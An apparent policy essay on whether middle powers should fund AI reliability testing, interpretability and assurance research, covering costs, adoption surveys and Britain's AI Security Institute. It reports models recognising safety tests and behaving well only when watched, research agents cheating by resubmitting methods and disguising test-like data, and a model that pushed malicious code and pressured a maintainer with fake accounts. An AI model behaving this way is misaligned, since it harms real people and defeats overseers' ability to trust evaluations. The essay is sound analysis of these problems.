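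| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

Checking a model's work can reduce errors as much as improving the model. If a separate program checks every step and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same as with a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. For some tasks, such as adding up an invoice, the checker can be ordinary software.

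Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a starting point. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The models tried each task three times in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the standard setup, the average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than five minutes, to 52% on the longest, which would take more than two hours.

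Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, because an agent that makes an early mistake tends to persist in it. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short tasks in a row. The formula's predictions were too high for some weaker models. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, for example, solved 76% of the short tasks, so it should have solved 33% of the long ones, but it solved only 22%. The prediction was too low for DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, which solved 85% of the long tasks rather than the predicted 74%. Long tasks may also contain harder steps than short ones.

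The decline also depended on the type of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 as the tasks got longer, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A ministry that wants to extract and compare information from files can therefore expect a much smaller decline than a software company. The ranking of models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on the short tasks, 95%, but solved only 67% of the longest ones, while three other models solved about 80% or more. A buyer who tested models only on short tasks would have chosen the wrong one for long work.

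### Consistency, rewording and confidence

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose a tax office tests two agents on ten kinds of letter, and both are right 80% of the time. One always handles eight kinds correctly and always fails on the other two, so the office can give those two kinds to clerks. The other is right 80% of the time on every kind, so clerks have to check every letter it handles.

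Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates these agents. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>,

and its overall score is the average across tasks. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, and one that it solves four times out of five scores 0.36. The first agent in the tax office would therefore score 1 and the second 0.36.

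The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The team ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and made the models' tools fail a fifth of the time.

Accuracy improved much more than reliability over the two years, and consistency hardly improved at all. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a user merely reworded the request. The newest models broke the airline's rules less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

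Agents also need to predict when they are likely to fail, so that they can ask for help. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models. But an agent that assigns 70% confidence to every task and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores don't help a clerk decide which answers to check. Agents' ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks.

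Other tests found serious overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at computer tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. A clinic that saves money by using a small model may therefore have to spend some of the savings on checking the model's answers.

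Careful measurement is itself a research problem. An earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Agents looked noticeably better calibrated without the faulty tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that comparing two setups on long, specialised tasks takes about five runs of each, because repeated runs often give different results.

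Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers deliberately trained for them. If so, publishing independent consistency scores might lead developers to improve consistency too, and would cost much less than inventing a new training method.

### Four ways to examine a model's computations

Behavioural tests can show that a model leaves out drug allergies, but not why. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token of a text.

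A **probe** checks the activations for one particular thing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected prompts with labels for "attack" or "harmless", ran them through Google's Gemini model and recorded the activations at a layer near the middle. They then trained a small classifier on the recordings. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations **x**<sub>*j*</sub> by a list of learned weights **w** and averages the results over the *n* tokens:

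score = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> **w** · **x**<sub>*j*</sub>.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can block the request or send it for a closer check. The probe reads activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The best probes performed about as well as a Gemini model that read and judged each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to that model reduced errors further, though the margin of error was wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, but they are fragile. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until researchers redesigned them, and attackers who adapt to the probes still get through.

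A probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** is meant to find a model's concepts without a list of what to expect. It turns the activations **x** into a much longer list **f**, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from **f**. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*f*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version and λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. Researchers then read the texts that make each entry large, and give it a label such as "legal language". They call these entries features.

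Such features can help a country examine a foreign model. Researchers in an Anthropic project that compared open-weight models found a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that controls how readily the model claims American superiority. The Chinese model they compared it with had no such feature. The method could not show whether Meta had put the feature there on purpose.

**Circuit tracing** follows the steps a model takes from a question to its answer. Researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later ones, and draw the strongest links as a graph. They test the graph by changing a feature. Suppose a model answers "krone" when asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, and the graph runs through a feature for Norway. Replacing that feature with one for Japan should change the answer to "yen". If it does not, the graph is wrong or incomplete. *AI Safety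 at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic has also found a small set of concepts that carry this kind of multi-step reasoning.

All these methods leave experts with a lot to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to turn activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the explanation has to contain useful information.

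Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The task was deliberately hard. Auditors who could read the explanations, but not the training data, found the motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. The explanations include invented details, and producing them for every token of a long conversation takes too much computing power.

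### Negative results and DeepMind's change of direction

Several teams have found that sparse autoencoders work less well than researchers hoped. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. Three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so an autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

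Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly on practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and simple probes did better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match most of the autoencoders' apparent successes.

Methods that produce plain language can fail too. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues, who extended work from LASR Labs, a London research programme. They gave open OLMo 2 models a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines, then trained oracles from them. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other. Anthropic's explanations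 also come from copies of the model under study, so they may similarly miss traits that the copies share with it.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, a goal it said still feels "far out of reach". The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well its autoencoders rebuilt activations, without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. It now starts from a task with a measurable result that bears on safety, and tries the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or training a probe.

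The essay's main example concerns safety tests, which are weaker because models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had recognised the tests and behaved well. Researchers repaired the test without needing to understand the whole model. They identified the pattern of activations that went with this recognition and subtracted part of it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

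Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really boring" but work, and that developers need to combine several methods. The interviewer, Wiblin, said Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

One critic of the essay replied that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be used. This supports public funding of the more ambitious research, since a company that has turned to practical tasks will do less of it. It also gives a finance ministry reason to expect slow and uncertain results. The DeepMind team does not rule out reaching the ambitious goals with more time and money.

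### What a testing body can certify

A testing body can already certify how often a system succeeds on a defined set of tasks, how much the results vary, and how much rewording the tasks affects them. It can also certify how often a probe catches a known type of misuse in a fixed set of examples. A hospital could use certificates like these to choose a system and decide which answers a doctor must check.

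Proving high reliability takes many tests. If a system passes all of about 300 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds more than 99% of the time. For 99.9%, the tester needs about 3,000 passes in a row. Running that many tests is easy for short letters but expensive for tasks that take hours. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can be before an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish a figure for 99% because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even METR's present evaluations take about 1,000 runs and one to two weeks. A certificate also applies only to the tasks and conditions tested, so the hospital would need new tests if its patients or forms changed.

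Nobody can certify that a large language model has no hidden goals. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit detects it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 10% to 8.6%. Finding a hidden goal is therefore much more informative than finding none. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than an audit, but so far proofs work only for very small networks.

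*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the American government favour interpretable systems when it buys AI. But it acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult, that standard measures may be premature and that companies expect to need five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably. A middle power that wants certificates soon would do better to start with reliability tests. Interpretability can help explain the failures those tests find.

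### What the work costs

How much compute this research needs depends largely on which models researchers study and how much of each model they need to see. Some of its advocates assume it needs people more than chips, and published projects give some evidence of whether they are right.

Some reliability research can be done without owning any chips. Khanal and colleagues at Northern Kentucky University paid an online service to run the ten models, and they estimate that all 23,392 runs cost $80–120. Almost any university could afford this, although testing the most expensive closed models would cost far more per run. The Princeton team received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, whose models it was testing. A public body should pay for such tests itself, so that its results do not depend on credits from the companies whose models it tests.

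Researchers need a model's weights and their own machine to study its activations or change its training. One chip is enough for a small open-weight model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested 1,601 methods of training models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters to behave better. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200, a version of Nvidia's H100 with more memory. That comes to about 800 chip-hours of training, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. A university group with one eight-chip server could do that much training in just over four days.

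Large open-weight models need more hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of one H200. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and takes up 2,000 gigabytes at that precision, so a group needs about 16 H200s to run it and several times as many to retrain it fully. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits would halve the number needed to run it.

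Using one chip all year, at an assumed C$4 an hour, adds about C$35,000 to a researcher's staff cost of C$300,000. Sixteen chips would add C$560,000, nearly twice the staff cost. The two costs are equal at about nine chips per researcher. Research on small models therefore needs people more than chips, but a group that works on the largest open-weight models all year could spend more on computing than on salaries. Sharing machines would lower the cost, since few researchers keep their chips busy all the time.

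Studying only small models would save money, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that the improvements from their methods held on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, but Kimi K2.5 has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest models they trained. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models are often less consistent, so studying a small model could understate that problem. Some failures may also appear only when capable agents work for days.

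A national programme could cover this work without a giant data centre. Giving 50 groups 16 chips each would take 800 chips, about 15% of the number in Britain's Isambard-AI. These groups could do very little on the small servers that many departments share, so a government that funds research on large models also has to provide some public compute.

More public compute would not give researchers access to a closed model's internals. Customers see the text that Gemini or Claude produces, but Google's probes and Anthropic's explanations use activations that only the developer can record. Anthropic has released its code and explanation tools for several open models, so outsiders can study the methods, but they need Anthropic's help to apply them to Claude.

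| Access | Published example | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of open models | Khanal and colleagues' reliability tests | $80–120 in total |
| Weights of small models | Chen and colleagues' training methods | One chip for 30 minutes per method |
| Weights of large models | Chen and colleagues' work on a 72-billion-parameter model | 12 AI agents for a week, plus the chips |
| A developer's internal access | Kramár and colleagues' probes | The developer's own machines |

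*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes that the US government obtain such access through a research consortium. Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would get early use of the results and full commercial rights. A middle power could offer a similar exchange, but American developers would have less reason to accept it from a country that buys little from them or has few researchers they need. Government testing institutes already get some access, though usually for particular tests rather than open-ended research.

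### When AI agents do the research

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study and wrote the code. The agents worked on ten measurable failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it. After another AI system checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results and build on each other's ideas. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the small model's general ability was rejected.

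The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one each method closed. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. They closed 82% for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. In all ten cases, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they kept the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

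This helps countries with little compute. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working the full 48 hours on each of the ten failures would have cost $9,600. A few people with one server could therefore test hundreds of ideas in a month. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, cost about $18,000 including training, which is still little for a national budget. Its agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. In 800 hours of work, they recovered 97% of the performance lost through the weaker supervision.

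But the agents could cost up to $9,600, about four times as much as the chips that trained the small models. Most of the money would go to an American company for the use of its model, and a foreign group could lose access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June. Open-weight models offer some protection, and one about as capable as Opus 4.8 probably exists already. Running it domestically might take 16 chips per copy, although one copy can serve several agents.

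Automation could also strengthen the leading developers' position. If progress comes from trying many ideas, a company that can run thousands of agents has an advantage over a university that can run five. Anthropic has also used agents on its own unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could have done. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

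The agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise training data that imitated the test. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. A public group that copied the approach would need people who could recognise such tricks, including new ones.

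Agents do best when a program can score their work, but much safety research can't be scored that way. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than chance. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used little computing power and could not search the web. More time might have improved both results.

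A funding agency therefore cannot yet let AI choose its projects, and it should not rely too heavily on a single panel of experts either. Chen and colleagues' agents avoided this difficulty because people had already decided which failures mattered and built tests for them. A hospital or tax office would need similar tests for its own work, and building them requires local records and expertise more than chips.

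## Who gains when one country pays for the research

A government that publishes the research it has paid for keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and is worth $2 billion to hospitals, banks and public offices around the world. A country that receives 2% of the benefit gets $40 million, so it would lose $60 million by paying alone. A coalition that receives 15% gets $300 million, three times the cost. Shares of this size are realistic, since Canada produces about 2% of the world's output, and Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan together produce about 16%.

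The programme is worth paying for if

*s* × *B* > *C*,

where *s* is the payer's share of the benefit, *B* is the worldwide benefit and *C* is the cost. In this example, *s* has to be more than 5%.

A coalition can still fail. If members divide the cost in proportion to their benefits, a country with a 2% share pays about $13 million and gets $40 million in benefits. If it stays out and the others go ahead, it gets the same benefits without paying. It can reasonably expect the others to go ahead, since they would still gain without it, but if enough countries reason this way, nobody pays.

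A country that wants to pay for the research alone has to raise its own share of the benefits. It could use the results sooner than other countries do, build an industry around them, or gain some influence over the foreign AI it depends on.

### Whether distrust limits the use of AI

Reliability research brings larger gains at home if unreliability is what stops domestic firms from using AI. The Government of Canada assumes something close to this. It notes that the country ranks 42nd out of 47 on trust in AI, and calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints". It wants to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

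The 12% figure is out of date. By spring 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI in the past year, three times the share two years earlier, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). TechInformed reports that the American figure for the same quarter was just over 21%, though the two countries' surveys are not identical. Canada's rapid growth suggests that distrust is not a firm barrier to businesses using AI.

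Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) asked businesses that did not plan to use AI why they did not, and allowed them to give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of businesses without plans |
|---|---|
| Not relevant to what the business sells | 78.1% |
| Too little knowledge of what AI can do | 11.3% |
| Privacy or security | 8.1% |
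| Technology not mature enough | 7.6% |
| Too expensive | 4.7% |
| Too few skilled workers | 4.6% |
| AI did not meet expectations | 1.5% |

Two-thirds of all businesses had no plans to use AI, but only about 5% of all businesses said this was because AI is immature. Of the reasons given, this is the closest to a complaint about reliability. More reliable AI would not by itself persuade most of the other businesses with no plans to use it.

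These averages include many farms, shops and building firms. Worries are more common among the kinds of business where Yilmaz and colleagues expect trust to matter. In the 2026 survey, 13.4% of all businesses said that cybersecurity or privacy limited their use of AI, compared with 26.4% in health care and 30.0% among businesses with at least 100 employees. Research could solve some of these problems, such as an agent that leaks patient records. Others need a clearer privacy law or a domestic data centre.

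#### What experiments show

Surveys record what managers believe is holding them back, but not what would happen if somebody removed the obstacle. A builder who calls AI irrelevant may never have seen a competitor use it to estimate costs. To test for a causal effect, researchers can give new information to randomly chosen firms or people and compare them with the rest.

Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave German firms evidence about productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry had adopted it. A year later, firms that had received the information were more likely to use AI if the person who read it had the authority to decide. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, studied 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries and told half of them how many similar firms had invested in AI. The informed firms planned to put 10.1% of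 their investment into AI over the next year, compared with 8.3% for the others. Both experiments raised firms' interest without making AI more reliable. Many firms apparently need to learn what AI is good for, though Baumann and colleagues measured plans rather than purchases.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) varied what people knew about the quality of AI systems. They had 330 people judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide themselves or leave the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while people working alone could expect to be right about 55% of the time. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the bad systems also had labels with high scores.

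Even an imperfect label can make AI worth using. If six of the ten systems are bad, a person who picks one at random will get the right answer

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

of the time, and would do better alone. The labels expose four of the bad systems. Four of the remaining six are good, so picking among those raises the success rate to 65%.

Participants used the labels to avoid bad systems, but they did not leave more decisions to AI overall. Another group had full information and could tell for certain which systems were good, yet it left only about 58% of decisions to them.

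Mathematical proofs alone are unlikely to reassure the public. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people imagined letting an automated adviser invest their inheritance. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences. Neither statement clearly changed how much people trusted the adviser or how much money they gave it. Learning whether an investment had succeeded or failed had a much larger effect. Procurement officers may respond differently, because they can ask an expert what a proof covers.

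People also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to its quality. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed an AI system's recommendations 4.3 percentage points less often when a human-resources specialist could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points as a result. More trust is not always better. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports that staff at a multinational company checked important answers from an AI tool before acting on them. "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", one employee said. Another thought that colleagues trusted the tool too much.

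None of these experiments tested whether independent evidence of reliability leads hospitals or banks to use AI more. A health ministry could offer the same diagnostic tool to 200 clinics, give a random half of them an independent test report, and compare use and errors between the two groups a year later. Finding enough participants may be the hardest part. In *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*, Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha report that a London trial offering shops, hotels and restaurants help with adopting AI recruited too few firms for a robust statistical analysis.

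#### From research to use at home

Canada's experience shows that strong AI research does not automatically lead businesses to use AI widely. The country ranked second in the world for top-tier AI researchers in 2024, but only 20th in the OECD for business use of AI in a study based on 2021 data. *AI Is Not Rocket Science* (Leyton-Brown, Heeren and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to the difficulty of matching firms with experts. AI researchers specialise in methods, so a company that sells medical-records software cannot tell which professor to call. The paper proposes a service to introduce firms to researchers, and a few hours of free advice for each firm. Professors who gave the advice would earn scholarships for their students.

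Early use could still bring gains that stay within the country. In the European experiment, firms that came to expect one percentage point more of their domestic competitors to invest in AI planned to devote 0.57 percentage points more of their own investment to it. Expectations about foreign competitors had no clear effect. If Canadian firms behave the same way, a programme that persuades some of them to adopt a well-tested system will influence other Canadian firms more than German ones, even if everyone can read the test results.

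### The market for assurance

Testing and certifying AI is a business as well as a public service, but estimates of its size are poor. The forecast Patriquin cited, of nearly 500% growth to $21 billion by 2035, implies worldwide sales of about $3.5 billion now. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance and added about £1 billion to the economy. Together, these figures would give Britain over a third of the world market, which is unlikely, so the two estimates probably count different products.

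Even under the optimistic forecast, a country with 5% of the market in 2035 would have sales of about $1 billion a year. The four largest American companies together invest that much in half a day. An industry of that size could repay a $100 million research programme, but it would not make up for losing a large part of a country's service jobs to foreign AI.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot fix the market by publishing more about their systems. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list to use against it, while a rival that stays silent does not. Investors struggle to tell the two companies apart. Of 56 venture capitalists who answered a survey, 73% expected companies that take more care over AI to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to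 assess the risks as good. An independent certificate would help investors if they trusted the organisation that issued it.

Governments can create demand by requiring tests, but that demand may come late. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. But in July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

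Canada plans to fund work on AI standards partly to help its companies sell abroad. This will help them only if foreign buyers accept Canadian certificates. If German hospitals, for example, do not, Canadian developers will have to pay for two sets of tests. But some of the testing is difficult to move abroad, because somebody has to test each system with the patients, forms and equipment of the hospital that will use it.

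### Whether the researchers stay

Research programmes also train people, who can move abroad. In 2013, Google bought a company that Geoffrey Hinton had started with two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI in San Francisco. Canada had supported the research for decades, but American companies earned most of the money from it.

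Canada still has about 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, five times its share of world output, which means many have stayed or moved there. That figure does not show whether a particular grant kept somebody in the country. To find out, a government could compare the later careers of people it funded with those of applicants it narrowly turned down.

The value of a programme depends heavily on how many researchers stay in the country. A country that pays for the $100 million programme alone ends up $60 million short. Suppose the programme trains 200 researchers, and half of them stay when they would otherwise have left. To cover that shortfall, each of those 100 would have to be worth an extra $600,000 to the country over a career, through taxes, new companies or advice to government. If only a quarter stay, each would have to be worth an extra $1.2 million.

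Training more people is relatively cheap. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, an extra graduate student costs a few tens of thousands of dollars a year, while a Canadian university already spends hundreds of thousands on each professor and their facilities. Many professors would supervise more students if they had the money.

### Competition from American laboratories

Middle powers do not have this field to themselves, because American laboratories and the National Science Foundation pay for similar research. A public programme is worth less if an American laboratory would have published the same results anyway. If the chance of that is *q*, the coalition's expected gain falls from $300 million to

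$300 million × (1 − *q*).

This covers the $100 million cost only if *q* is below two-thirds.

Companies are likely to develop methods that improve commercial products, such as training agents to recognise when they are likely to fail. They are much less likely to develop tests based on a country's own health records or on languages with few speakers. They are least likely to provide independent checks on the laboratories, because no company can check itself independently. Companies also change their priorities. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team and Microsoft closed its ethics and society division. A middle power therefore has a better case for funding local tests and independent checks than for competing over general methods.

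### What Britain gained from its institute

Britain's AI Security Institute provides the best evidence on whether testing brings influence. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also received early access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that the institute had run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with earlier ones.

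The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

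British officials therefore had an independent measurement of a danger they would otherwise have known about mainly from the developer's statements. The tests also changed the institute's view of how fast the danger was growing. In November 2025, it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview then exceeded even the faster trend.

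#### The July incident

In July 2026, models in the institute's hacking tests acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm, but that the institute had to improve its monitoring and the barriers between its tests and the internet.

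Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in a simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A bank that plans to let agents work unsupervised could use this finding even if no developer acts on it.

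#### What developers changed

It is harder to show that developers changed their models because of the institute. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers still got round some of them within days. Anthropic analysed the July incident itself. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. In December 2026, the institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes good behaviour in those tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

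#### Access that depends on Washington

The institute's access also proved insecure. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, reports suggested that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let it test their next models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and was now reversing that decision.

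Britain has received early warnings, skilled testers and attention from other governments for its money. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said after the Mythos tests that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. But the United States did not exempt Britain when it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June, and Britain could not stop Washington from interrupting the tests. The institute also publishes much of what it learns, so other countries benefit without paying for the research.

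### Whether middle powers can steer frontier development

Leicht argued in January 2026 that middle powers cannot influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models, and that safety advocates should stop asking them to try. The EU tries to influence them by setting conditions for selling in its market. Leicht thinks this approach works best when an issue gets little attention, because technical officials can then set rules before senior politicians get involved. AI now gets far too much attention for that, and a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the US government for help.

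Leicht expects even less from international agreements, because the United Nations has no power over an issue when a major power objects. A paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposes a more forceful plan, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht praises the paper's honesty about what success would require, but thinks the plan could not win political support, partly because each middle power could gain a great deal by defecting.

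Leicht also thinks these attempts do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. Advocates who ask a government to use its limited bargaining power for the world's benefit lose influence over decisions at home, such as how to protect the country from AI-assisted crime or mass unemployment. Leicht would rather see them work on those problems. Criminals and terrorists may strike first at rich countries that are slow to prepare. Europe's rearmament could fund defensive technology. Better preparation would also make the world more stable, because a government that felt threatened by AI might start a conflict or try to stop chip supplies.

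The events of autumn 2026 support part of this argument. The US government blocked British testing, and the British government could not prevent it. But the block seems to have lasted only about a month, and the institute had gained its access by doing tests that developers found useful, without a law or a threat. Leicht's objections apply mainly to regulation, treaties and coercion, and much less to technical work like this. They also depend on a clearer line between development and use than exists in practice. The same test can help a hospital choose a model, help a power company prepare for attacks and show a developer what to fix.

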